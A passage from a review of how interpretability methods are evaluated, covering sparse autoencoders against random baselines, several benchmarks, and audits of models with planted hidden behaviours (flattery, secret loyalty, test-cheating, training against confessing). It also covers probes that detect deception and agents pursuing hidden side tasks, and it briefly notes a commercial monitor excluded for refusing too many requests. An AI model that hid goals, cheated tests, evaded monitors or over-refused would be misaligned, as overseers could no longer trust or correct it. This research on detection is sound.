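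| Control | Trained | New random noise at every occurrence of a token |

In the control, the same word gets a different vector each time it appears, whereas in the other versions it always enters the network as the same vector, even if that vector is random.

For each SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features and used a language model to judge from each feature's description whether the right tokens were marked in a text. Their measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the judge ranks a correct marking above an incorrect one. For the largest Pythia model, the curves for the trained and randomised models overlap, while the control stays near 0.5. Among the sample features printed for layers 0 and 4, the four from the trained model score between 0.84 and 0.99, and the four from the control score between 0.46 and 0.57. The randomised models are also broadly closer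 to the trained model than to the control on explained variance and similar measures.

Loss recovered is not a useful measure for a randomised model. The model predicts very badly whether it receives the original vectors or the reconstructions, so there is hardly any performance to recover.

The study's title is stronger than its results, which vary between models. In the smallest models, randomised versions scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that found clear differences between trained and randomised models, one of one-layer transformers and one of models trained on chess. They suggest that in language, unlike in chess, rare items in the input tend to correspond to meaningful concepts, so even a random network passes on something that can be described.

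The features differ more than the scores do. One feature in layer 12 of the Step 0 model activates on the word "trainers". Its top examples include staff at a tennis club, equipment for medical training and a brand of running shoe. By contrast, one feature in layer 8 of the trained model is described as relating to economic concepts, development and business.

To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which is higher when the activity is spread more widely. In the trained model, entropy rises with depth. For example, two sample features in layer 0 have entropies of 0.01 and 0.05, and two in layer 24 have 0.74 and 0.45. In the randomised models, entropy tends to be lower and doesn't rise in this way. Their features also become harder to describe as their activity spreads, whereas some features in the trained model respond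 to many tokens and still fit their descriptions.

If a feature in a random network detects the word "tasks", a description that says so deserves a high interpretability score. But that score isn't evidence that the model learned the feature. The score is also a poor guide to the quality of the SAE as a whole. On the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, a deliberately tiny SAE was clearly worse than a normal one on explained variance and loss recovered, but had similar interpretability scores.

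### When the true features are known

With artificial data, experimenters can choose the features and check whether an SAE finds them. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial representation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They trained four SAE designs with 3,200 features each and about 20 active at a time, the same numbers as in the data. They compared each true direction with the closest SAE direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

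When all true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design that arranges features in a hierarchy) recovered almost none, although their explained variance was about 0.67. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a match with similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 representations to 1 in 300,000. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered between 7% and 9%. They recovered almost exclusively the most common features.

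These percentages are compatible because explained variance gives a common feature more weight than a rare one, while the recovery rate counts each feature once. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common fraction q of the features accounts for about 1 − 10^(−4.3q) of all occurrences, so the top 7% to 9% account for 50% to 59%, and the top 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that finds 8% of the features may be adequate for summarising typical text, but it would be useless for finding a feature that appears once in 10,000 tokens.

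Recovery is the closest thing in this field to an absolute measure of quality. It compares the SAE with the true features rather than with another SAE, and random directions in 100 dimensions would practically never reach a similarity of 0.8. But the result applies only to data generated in a particular way. Heap and colleagues used 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. SAEs of the classic design recovered these features almost perfectly, given enough directions and the right sparsity penalty.

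### What is lost with a real model

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so nobody can calculate a recovery rate, and such a list may not exist. The artificial data is a sparse sum of fixed directions because the experimenters made it that way, but for a language model this structure is the hypothesis that SAEs are supposed to help test. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, which is evidence against the idea that each run recovers the one true set.

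Korznikov and colleagues argue that their artificial test is, if anything, too easy, because real features are correlated and theirs are independent. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true ones. But their test is harder than the real task in another respect. It has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or one for every five dimensions, while a typical SAE in their Gemma experiments has 160 in 2,304, or one for every 14. Active features that share less space overlap more and are harder to separate. (This assumes that Gemma's features point in random directions, which nobody knows.)

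The ranking of designs on artificial data may not hold for real representations either. TopK recovered features much better than other designs on artificial data, but it had no similar advantage over the baselines that Korznikov and colleagues built for real representations. They call its superior recovery an artefact of the simplified set-up.

### SAEs with frozen parts

These baselines are SAEs in which some parts keep their random starting values, or stay close to them, while training adjusts the rest. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing uses a single feature.

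| Version | What training can change | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Everything | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Encoder, and directions within a similarity of 0.8 to their random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | Encoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | Decoder and activation thresholds | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

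Korznikov and colleagues say in their summary that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing and editing figures come from different baselines, and no frozen version in the table matches the trained SAE on both. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing but only 0.66 on probing.

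The comparison also depends on the score for doing nothing. If an edit that does nothing scores 0.5, the frozen decoder achieves only about a quarter of the trained SAE's improvement over that baseline. On layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing. The frozen versions score close to them there, but this may be because none of the SAEs edits much better than doing nothing.

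Korznikov and colleagues also used three random seeds per version to test whether the trained SAEs' leads could be due to chance. The leads were statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-feature probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The other comparisons do not show that the versions are equal, because a test with only three seeds can easily miss a real difference. "Match" is therefore too strong as a general description, although many of the gaps are surprisingly small.

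### What the frozen baselines rule out

A frozen SAE is only partly random, because its other parts still learn. This matters most for interpretability and sparse probing, which depend only on when each feature is active. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and it still learns in the frozen-decoder versions. The good scores of these versions show that an SAE can have describable features without learning the directions in its decoder, but they don't show that the SAE learned nothing.

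For these two scores, the frozen encoder is the more informative baseline because it fixes almost everything about when a feature is active. It does clearly worse than the trained SAE, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 on interpretability, while the trained SAE averages 0.90. On probing it scores 0.64, still well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results partly to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any given property by luck, and the experimenter picks the best one.

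The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point is 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular one (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), and training can set the perpendicular direction. If that direction matches a real feature, the decoder direction has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature, compared with typically about 0.02 for two random directions in 2,304 dimensions.

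Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any given real feature has a similarity of at least 0.8 to some starting direction is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE must work by combining nearly fixed random directions. The calculation rules out a close match to an arbitrary feature, but a partial match is still possible. Their results with tighter limits support their view better. At a limit of 0.95, the perpendicular part shrinks to 0.31, yet the probing score falls only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

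The experiments show that a score of 0.7 on sparse probing or 0.9 on interpretability does not establish that an SAE's directions are the model's own, although this is a common inference. An SAE with random or partly random directions can score almost as well. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training the frozen versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure separately. The claim that an SAE finds meaningful features then becomes a relative claim that other researchers can check.

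### SAEs against simpler methods

Another approach is to test whether SAEs are better than other tools at a given task. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model, which means changing its internal vectors so that it writes about the concept. It tested two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website with machine-written descriptions of SAE features.

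For each concept, a language model wrote 72 training examples that contain it, and Wu and colleagues paired these with 72 that don't. The simplest method, difference in means, finds a direction by subtracting the average representation of the examples without the concept from the average of those with it. Steering with a direction means adding a multiple of it to the model's vectors.

A language model then gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and one with 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. The table gives averages over the four layers. The detection score is again the area under the ROC curve.

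| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking the model in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
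| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts, without the model | 0.914 | – |

Ordinary probes beat SAE features at detection, but much of the gap comes from choosing the SAE feature by its description. Choosing it with labelled examples instead raises the SAE's score from 0.695 to 0.917. That is below the linear probe's 0.940 and barely above the 0.914 from counting words, so the detection task provides little evidence about what any of these methods gets from the model. Korznikov and colleagues also cite Kantamneni and colleagues' 2025 case study of sparse probing as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly across tasks.

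The linear probe is one of the best detectors, but it does worse than the SAE at steering. A direction can be good for detecting a concept without being good for steering the model toward it. The claim that simple baselines beat SAEs at steering is therefore true of prompting and difference in means, but not of probes.

The comparison is not quite even because the supervised methods had 144 examples per concept, while the SAE had only a description that another program generated. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions explain at least part of the SAE's low scores.

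### The reply

To address this point, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the descriptions with tags that people had given to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They measured how well each feature's activity in a post predicts each tag. They dropped tags that had few posts, as well as features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They then used these features to steer the larger Gemma model on AxBench's test, choosing the best steering strength for each feature.

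On several of the sites, the SAE features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA averaged 0.59 on this model and the SAE averaged 0.17. Prompting still scored higher. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features under their Neuronpedia descriptions and got scores largely consistent with the low SAE scores in AxBench, so the improvement doesn't come from a difference in how they ran the test.

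This is good evidence that the low scores in AxBench do not apply to all SAE features. The evidence for the title's claim, that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, is weaker. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used other concepts and layers, and did not run LoRA on the ones they used. Their concepts also seem to be easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. Their method now relies on labelled data, but they did not test the natural baseline, difference in means computed from the same Stack Exchange posts.

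Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the 50 pairs that matched best, while AxBench sampled from the whole list. Their chosen features still steered better than random features under the original Neuronpedia descriptions, so some of the gain comes from the selection and not the new labels. The two studies are compatible, since a typical SAE feature steers poorly under its public description but a carefully selected one can steer fairly well.

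Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering confirms a feature's label, because it is a causal test and not just a correlation in one dataset. Successful steering does confirm that pushing along the feature's direction makes the model write about, for example, baseball. But it doesn't show whether the feature is active only when a text is about baseball. To check that, one would have to look at the encoder.

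### Uses that these tests leave out

In AxBench, the experimenter always starts with a concept. This suits supervised methods, which need one, as Wu and colleagues point out. The main attraction of SAEs is that they might reveal a concept nobody had thought of, and neither the benchmark nor the reply measures how often this happens. Experimenters could test this by giving some researchers a trained SAE and others a frozen one, and counting how many correct and previously unknown facts about the model each group finds in the same time.

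The tests also provide little evidence about using SAEs to suppress a behaviour. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs offered the best available trade-off for stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) in its code. Korznikov and colleagues also did not evaluate transcoders or crosscoders, which are related methods. The frozen baselines would work for these too, but the size of the gap could be quite different.

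## Measuring progress in making models less opaque

Researchers test SAEs against frozen and random versions partly to find out whether interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, is making progress. To say that models have become less opaque, researchers need a measure of opacity that means the same thing at the earlier and later dates, and such a measure is hard to find.

### Opaque to whom, and when

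The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of opacity while writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for anyone to check step by step. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

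A model can therefore become less opaque to the team that studies it while staying just as opaque to a regulator or a user. What counts as relevant also varies from person to person. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs as part of the justification and another finds too trivial to count.

Taken literally, Humphreys's definition of opacity is all-or-nothing. A process is opaque to someone who knows 999 of its 1,000 relevant elements, just as it is to someone who knows none. Humphreys leaves it to readers to define partial opacity, and anyone who says "we understand 30% of this model" needs such a definition. They have to say who "we" are, what the understanding is for, and what they are counting, because parameters, SAE features and kinds of behaviour would all give different percentages.

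Even with an agreed unit, nobody knows the total. Suppose a team understands 30 of the 100 elements it thinks matter. While working out 10 more, it discovers another 100 that it had overlooked. The share it understands falls from 30% to 20%, although it understands more elements than before.

Counting the properties that probes can decode doesn't avoid the problem, because the count isn't a share of anything. The properties can overlap, as do the tense of the main verb and whether the sentence describes a past event. The model may also not use a property that a probe can decode. And the list of properties has no end. If the vector for the last token determines the whole prompt, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved for decoder-only models, a powerful enough probe could decode any property of the prompt, even from an untrained model. The count then depends mainly on how many properties people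 have labeled.

A similar difficulty affects what Barez and colleagues call the *interpretability gap*, the disparity between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap could widen as models scale. This is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement, because capability and understanding have no common unit.

### When the score rises and the margin falls

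A series of relative scores can show something narrower, such as whether a method's lead over a baseline has grown. In the invented example below, the same method reads the same property from two generations of a model.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the trained network (%) | 80 | 90 |
| Accuracy on the untrained network (%) | 60 | 78 |
| Margin (points) | 20 | 12 |
| Position between the untrained network and 100% | 50% | 55% |

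The raw score improves by 10 points while the margin shrinks by 8. The position between floor and ceiling improves slightly, because the higher baseline leaves less room above it. The newer model is better for someone who only wants to read the property from it. But the smaller margin is evidence against the claim that training now contributes more, and only the position between floor and ceiling, in the last row, supports that claim.

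None of the rows shows that interpretability methods have improved, since the method stayed the same. To show that, researchers would have to run an older and a newer method on the same model.

The fall in the margin could also be noise. If each score comes from 100 independent test examples, the change in the margin has a standard error of about 8 points, as large as the change itself. With 1,000 examples, the standard error is about 2.6 points.

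For a trend to mean anything, four things have to stay fixed, and a new model can disturb each of them.

| What has to stay fixed | How a new model can disturb it |
|---|---|
| The properties | The older model may hardly have represented some of them |
| The data | The newer model may have seen the test examples in training |
| The baseline | An untrained copy needs the new architecture, so its score changes even if the recipe doesn't |
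| The probe budget | Vectors twice as long give a linear probe twice as many weights |

Researchers can build the baseline by the same rule each time and rerun it on every model instead of reusing an old figure, though the baseline can't stay the same in every respect. When they have to replace a test, perhaps because models now score near 100%, they can run both the old and new tests on at least one model to see how the two scales relate.

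### Shared benchmarks

A benchmark fixes many of these choices for everyone who uses it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored over 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. Until then, researchers had compared most new designs on one trade-off, between accurate reconstruction and a small number of active features. SAEBench includes this trade-off along with automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing.

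It also tests whether features keep concepts separate. One test detects *absorption*, in which a feature for "starts with S" is active on most such words but inactive on an arbitrary few because more specific features are active instead. Another uses a probe that should predict profession but has learned to rely on gender. The experimenter sets a small number of gender-related features to zero and checks whether the probe gets better at predicting profession.

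The choice of measure changed the ranking of designs. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with the same number of active features, but at typical levels of sparsity they did best on five of the eight measures. Enlarging the SAEs from about 4,000 to 65,000 features generally improved reconstruction and automated interpretability, but for most designs it made absorption worse and the removal of gender less effective. Whether a larger SAE is an advance therefore depends on what it is used for. Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the measures into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary.

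The ranking also changed with the model. Matryoshka was clearly better at removing gender on Gemma-2-2B, but had no such advantage on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the small model represents professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work. A trend line from Pythia to Gemma would mix any progress in SAEs with this change in what the test measures.

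*MIB*, the work of Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark with four tasks, compares a wider range of methods. One of its two tracks concerns *circuits*, the parts of a model, and the connections between them, that matter most for a task. To score a circuit C, the experimenter replaces everything outside it with values from a different input and calculates

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

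where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the other input, N is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every part replaced. A circuit that behaves like the whole model on this measure scores 1.

Larger circuits usually do better, so Mueller and colleagues test circuits with 0.1% to 100% of the connections and measure the area between the resulting curve and 1, with a smaller area being better. In a footnote, they describe their treatment of circuit size as useful mainly for relative comparisons, "rather than an absolute measure".

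They also trained a small model to use a circuit they had chosen, so they could check whether each method found the right connections. The table compares these results with the area scores on the task about Juana and Kristi.

| Method | GPT-2 Small: area (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5: area (lower is better) | Known circuit: area under ROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
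| Replacing each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Estimating those effects from gradients, in several steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Matching vectors, with no intervention | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Replacing each connection in turn gives the best score on GPT-2 but does worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples, which may explain some of its failures. Gradient estimates and vector matching tie on the known circuit, but their scores differ widely on GPT-2. Success on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a method will succeed on the other.

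The other track evaluates methods for finding the part of a vector that holds an intermediate variable, using interchange intervention accuracy as the score. In multiple-choice science questions, one such variable is the position of the right answer. For this variable, distributed alignment search averaged 76% across Gemma's layers, compared with 63% for a selection of raw vector entries and 54% for a selection of SAE features. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than the raw entries.

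They also say that their results increase their confidence in "real progress in the field". A ranking made at one date can support this only if it includes both older and newer methods, and MIB includes some of each. For example, it includes a method that estimates effects from gradients in one step and a refinement that uses several. On the task about Juana and Kristi, the refinement reduces the area for Qwen from 0.15 to 0.02, but on the hardest science questions it increases the area for Llama from 0.18 to 0.22. This is progress on some tasks, and the poor result for SAEs is a reason not to assume that newer kinds of methods are better.

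A fixed benchmark can still test different models on different examples. In the track on intermediate variables, Mueller and colleagues drop the examples that a model gets wrong. Llama gets 96% of the additions in the public test set right, and Gemma gets 65%, so their scores on addition cover different problems. Comparing two methods on one model avoids this.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark. Methods that used nonlinear functions made substantial gains at finding intermediate variables. These gains need checking against untrained models, because Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores on such models with nonlinear maps. MIB partly guards against this problem. Its private test set for the task about Juana and Kristi uses new names, and new names alone made one such map fail.

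### Does a young field need benchmarks?

Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, two researchers at Anthropic, have defended qualitative work in interpretability research because the field is still working out its goals. They think it needs room to explore without fixed metrics or settled conventions for what counts as a result.

Christopher Potts, one of the creators of AxBench, sympathises but worries that without benchmarks, well-known groups would still get attention while everyone else would have to keep justifying their assumptions. With benchmarks, an unfamiliar idea that does well is likely to be considered, whoever proposed it. He accepts that benchmarks can lead people to refine old ideas instead of trying new ones. But he points out that his group built AxBench in a few months on a small budget, so a large laboratory could afford to make new benchmarks as its ideas change.

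SAEBench gives each side some support. Researchers had used the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity as an informal benchmark, and Matryoshka SAEs looked slightly worse on it than competing SAEs, which illustrates the danger of settling on a metric too early. But researchers needed a broader set of scores to show the strengths of Matryoshka SAEs in a form that others could check.

Unlike tests of translation or arithmetic, interpretability benchmarks also require researchers to know how a model works before they can grade an explanation of it. Researchers don't know which method a model learned through ordinary training. They can force it to learn a particular one, as in MIB's known circuit, but the resulting model may be unlike those that people use. Potts's argument seems right about comparisons between methods, but a rising score on any one benchmark doesn't necessarily measure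 how much less opaque models have become.

### Models with a planted trait

In an *alignment audit*, an investigator looks for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. When researchers have planted the behaviour themselves, they can check the investigator's answer. Early audits of this kind used teams of people who didn't know what to look for. In a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a hidden objective. These audits are hard to repeat because the same people can't take part again once they know the answer.

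In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They made four versions of the model for each behaviour, training two on sample conversations and two on documents describing it. In each pair, they trained one version more strongly than the other against confessing.

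The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then makes ten guesses, and a run succeeds if any is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times with each tool on each of the 56 models.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which doesn't examine the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It uses a helper model to write many opening passages, which the audited model continues as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

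Tools that look inside a model helped on some models and hurt on others. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 points. Steering the models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3% overall, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

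These figures measure a tool together with the agent that uses it. On a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. On a model that wrote code to cheat on tests, the SAE showed relevant features about programming problems, but the agent failed to work out what they meant. A better agent might have succeeded with the same information. Anyone who repeats the audit with a stronger agent therefore has to rerun the chat-only condition too, or the agent's improvement will look like progress in interpretability.

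A run without access to the model would be another useful baseline. With ten guesses, an agent might well name flattery or self-promotion by luck. The difference between its score and 35.5% would show how much chatting with the model contributes.

The larger uncertainty is whether planted traits resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, which may make the trait easier to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), whose experiments include four techniques for examining a model's internals, argues that a planted trait's readability depends strongly on how researchers trained it into the model.

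Whether an internal tool helps an auditor also depends on the content of the trait. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent audited models with planted biases. All three internal tools helped it identify biases about race, but steering lowered its recovery score for biases about age by 0.21. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) scores a tool by how much it improves an agent's predictions, and says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

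Planted traits are good for comparing two tools on the same models, but a detection rate of 58% on AuditBench doesn't imply that the same audit would find 58% of the problems in a model without planted traits.

### What the text already shows

A tool that examines a model's internals may seem powerful while adding nothing if the model's words already reveal what it is doing. *Pando* (2026) therefore compares such tools with a baseline that has the same budget and the same questions and answers. It also varies whether the model explains its own behaviour truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting the model worked at least as well as every such tool.

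In 2025, Parrack and colleagues proposed a measure for lie detection called the *black-to-white performance boost*, which is the score of a monitor that can use a probe minus the score of one that only reads the text. A probe's raw score does not show this difference. For example, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues report areas under the ROC curve between 0.96 and 0.999 in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. With a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

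They still call this insufficient as a robust defence. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, about ten in every eleven alarms would be false. The scores also don't show how many of the same lies a careful reader of the text would have caught.

A contest in July 2026 allowed a fairly clean comparison between detectors that use only text and detectors that can also read the model's internals. Each kind had its own track, and EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, entered versions of the same detector in both. The table gives areas under the ROC curve, averaged over three families of models, on the contest's two validation sets.

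| Detector | Iris | Notus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' text-only judge | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, text and internals | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

The detector with access to internals scores 0.187 higher than the organisers' judge. The text-only version scores 0.168 higher, so about nine tenths of the improvement came from reading the text better, and the internals added only 0.019. For one family of models on Notus, adding internals even lowered the score, from 0.923 to 0.905.

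The small boost doesn't prove that the internals hold little extra information. EleutherAI put most of its effort into the text method and used its probe only in certain conversations. Each of the five linear probes it tested gave reversed results on at least one kind of data outside its training set, which made probes hard to rely on. EleutherAI also found that Iris was nearly useless for telling good detectors apart, since the organisers' judge already scored close to the maximum.

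Trends in this boost can also be misleading. If language models become better at reading other models' text, the text-only baseline rises and the boost may shrink even while probes improve, as in the example of 80 and 90. If models stop writing out their reasoning, the baseline may fall, and the boost would then grow without any advance in interpretability.

### A goal for 2027 and a claim from 2026

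In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. As worded, the goal is absolute because it includes no baseline. It also doesn't specify which problems count or what detection rate would be reliable. If audits that only read text came to detect most problems, interpretability could meet the goal without finding any problems those audits miss.

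"Most" is the hardest word to check, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Two teams working independently could roughly estimate the number. Suppose one finds 20 problems, the other finds 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's problems. If it has also found about half of all problems, there are roughly 50, and the first team has found 40% of them. Some problems may be hard for both teams to find, which would make the true total higher, so 40% is probably an overestimate.

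AuditBench avoids the problem of the unknown total because each model has one planted behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than half of the runs, but this was a text tool, and the agent could make ten guesses per run. The result neither meets Amodei's goal nor shows that it cannot be met. It does suggest that a checkable version of the goal would state the models and the budget, and include a comparison with text alone.

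A claim by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) is closer to that form. They trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, labelled by whether the model says something it believes to be false. They then used the probes to watch AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. The probe's score was the difference between its readings for the answers "No" and "Yes".

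On the SHADE-Arena tasks, the best probe reached an area under the ROC curve of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On the BashArena tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore specify what they are comparing the probes with, and they add that the probes take far less compute to run.

The comparison still omits some strong competing methods. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't give the monitors the agent's written reasoning, because future models may not reveal their plans there. On SHADE-Arena, they also excluded commercial monitors such as Claude Opus 5.5, which refused too many requests. A text classifier trained on the same conversations would be another useful comparison, because some of the probes' lead could come from the training examples rather than from access to the model's internals. The lead on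 BashArena is only 0.4 points, so the wording of the inserted question could matter, and the researchers used a more specific question there than on SHADE-Arena.

Another of their experiments removes the text's contribution almost entirely. It uses two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. With the reasoning removed, their conversations have the same structure, so a reader of the text should do no better than chance. The probe told the two models apart with a score of 99.5%.

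Because the two models have different weights, the probe might have responded to some difference between them unrelated to lying. A further test reduces this concern because it used only one model. Probes distinguished conversations about that model's true hidden goal from conversations about other goals, with scores of up to 99.7%.

Hollinsworth and colleagues note that Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective in this kind of test earlier in 2026. If the two studies used comparable models and questions, the later result is a real advance in detecting this kind of lie, and it could not have come from reading the text better.
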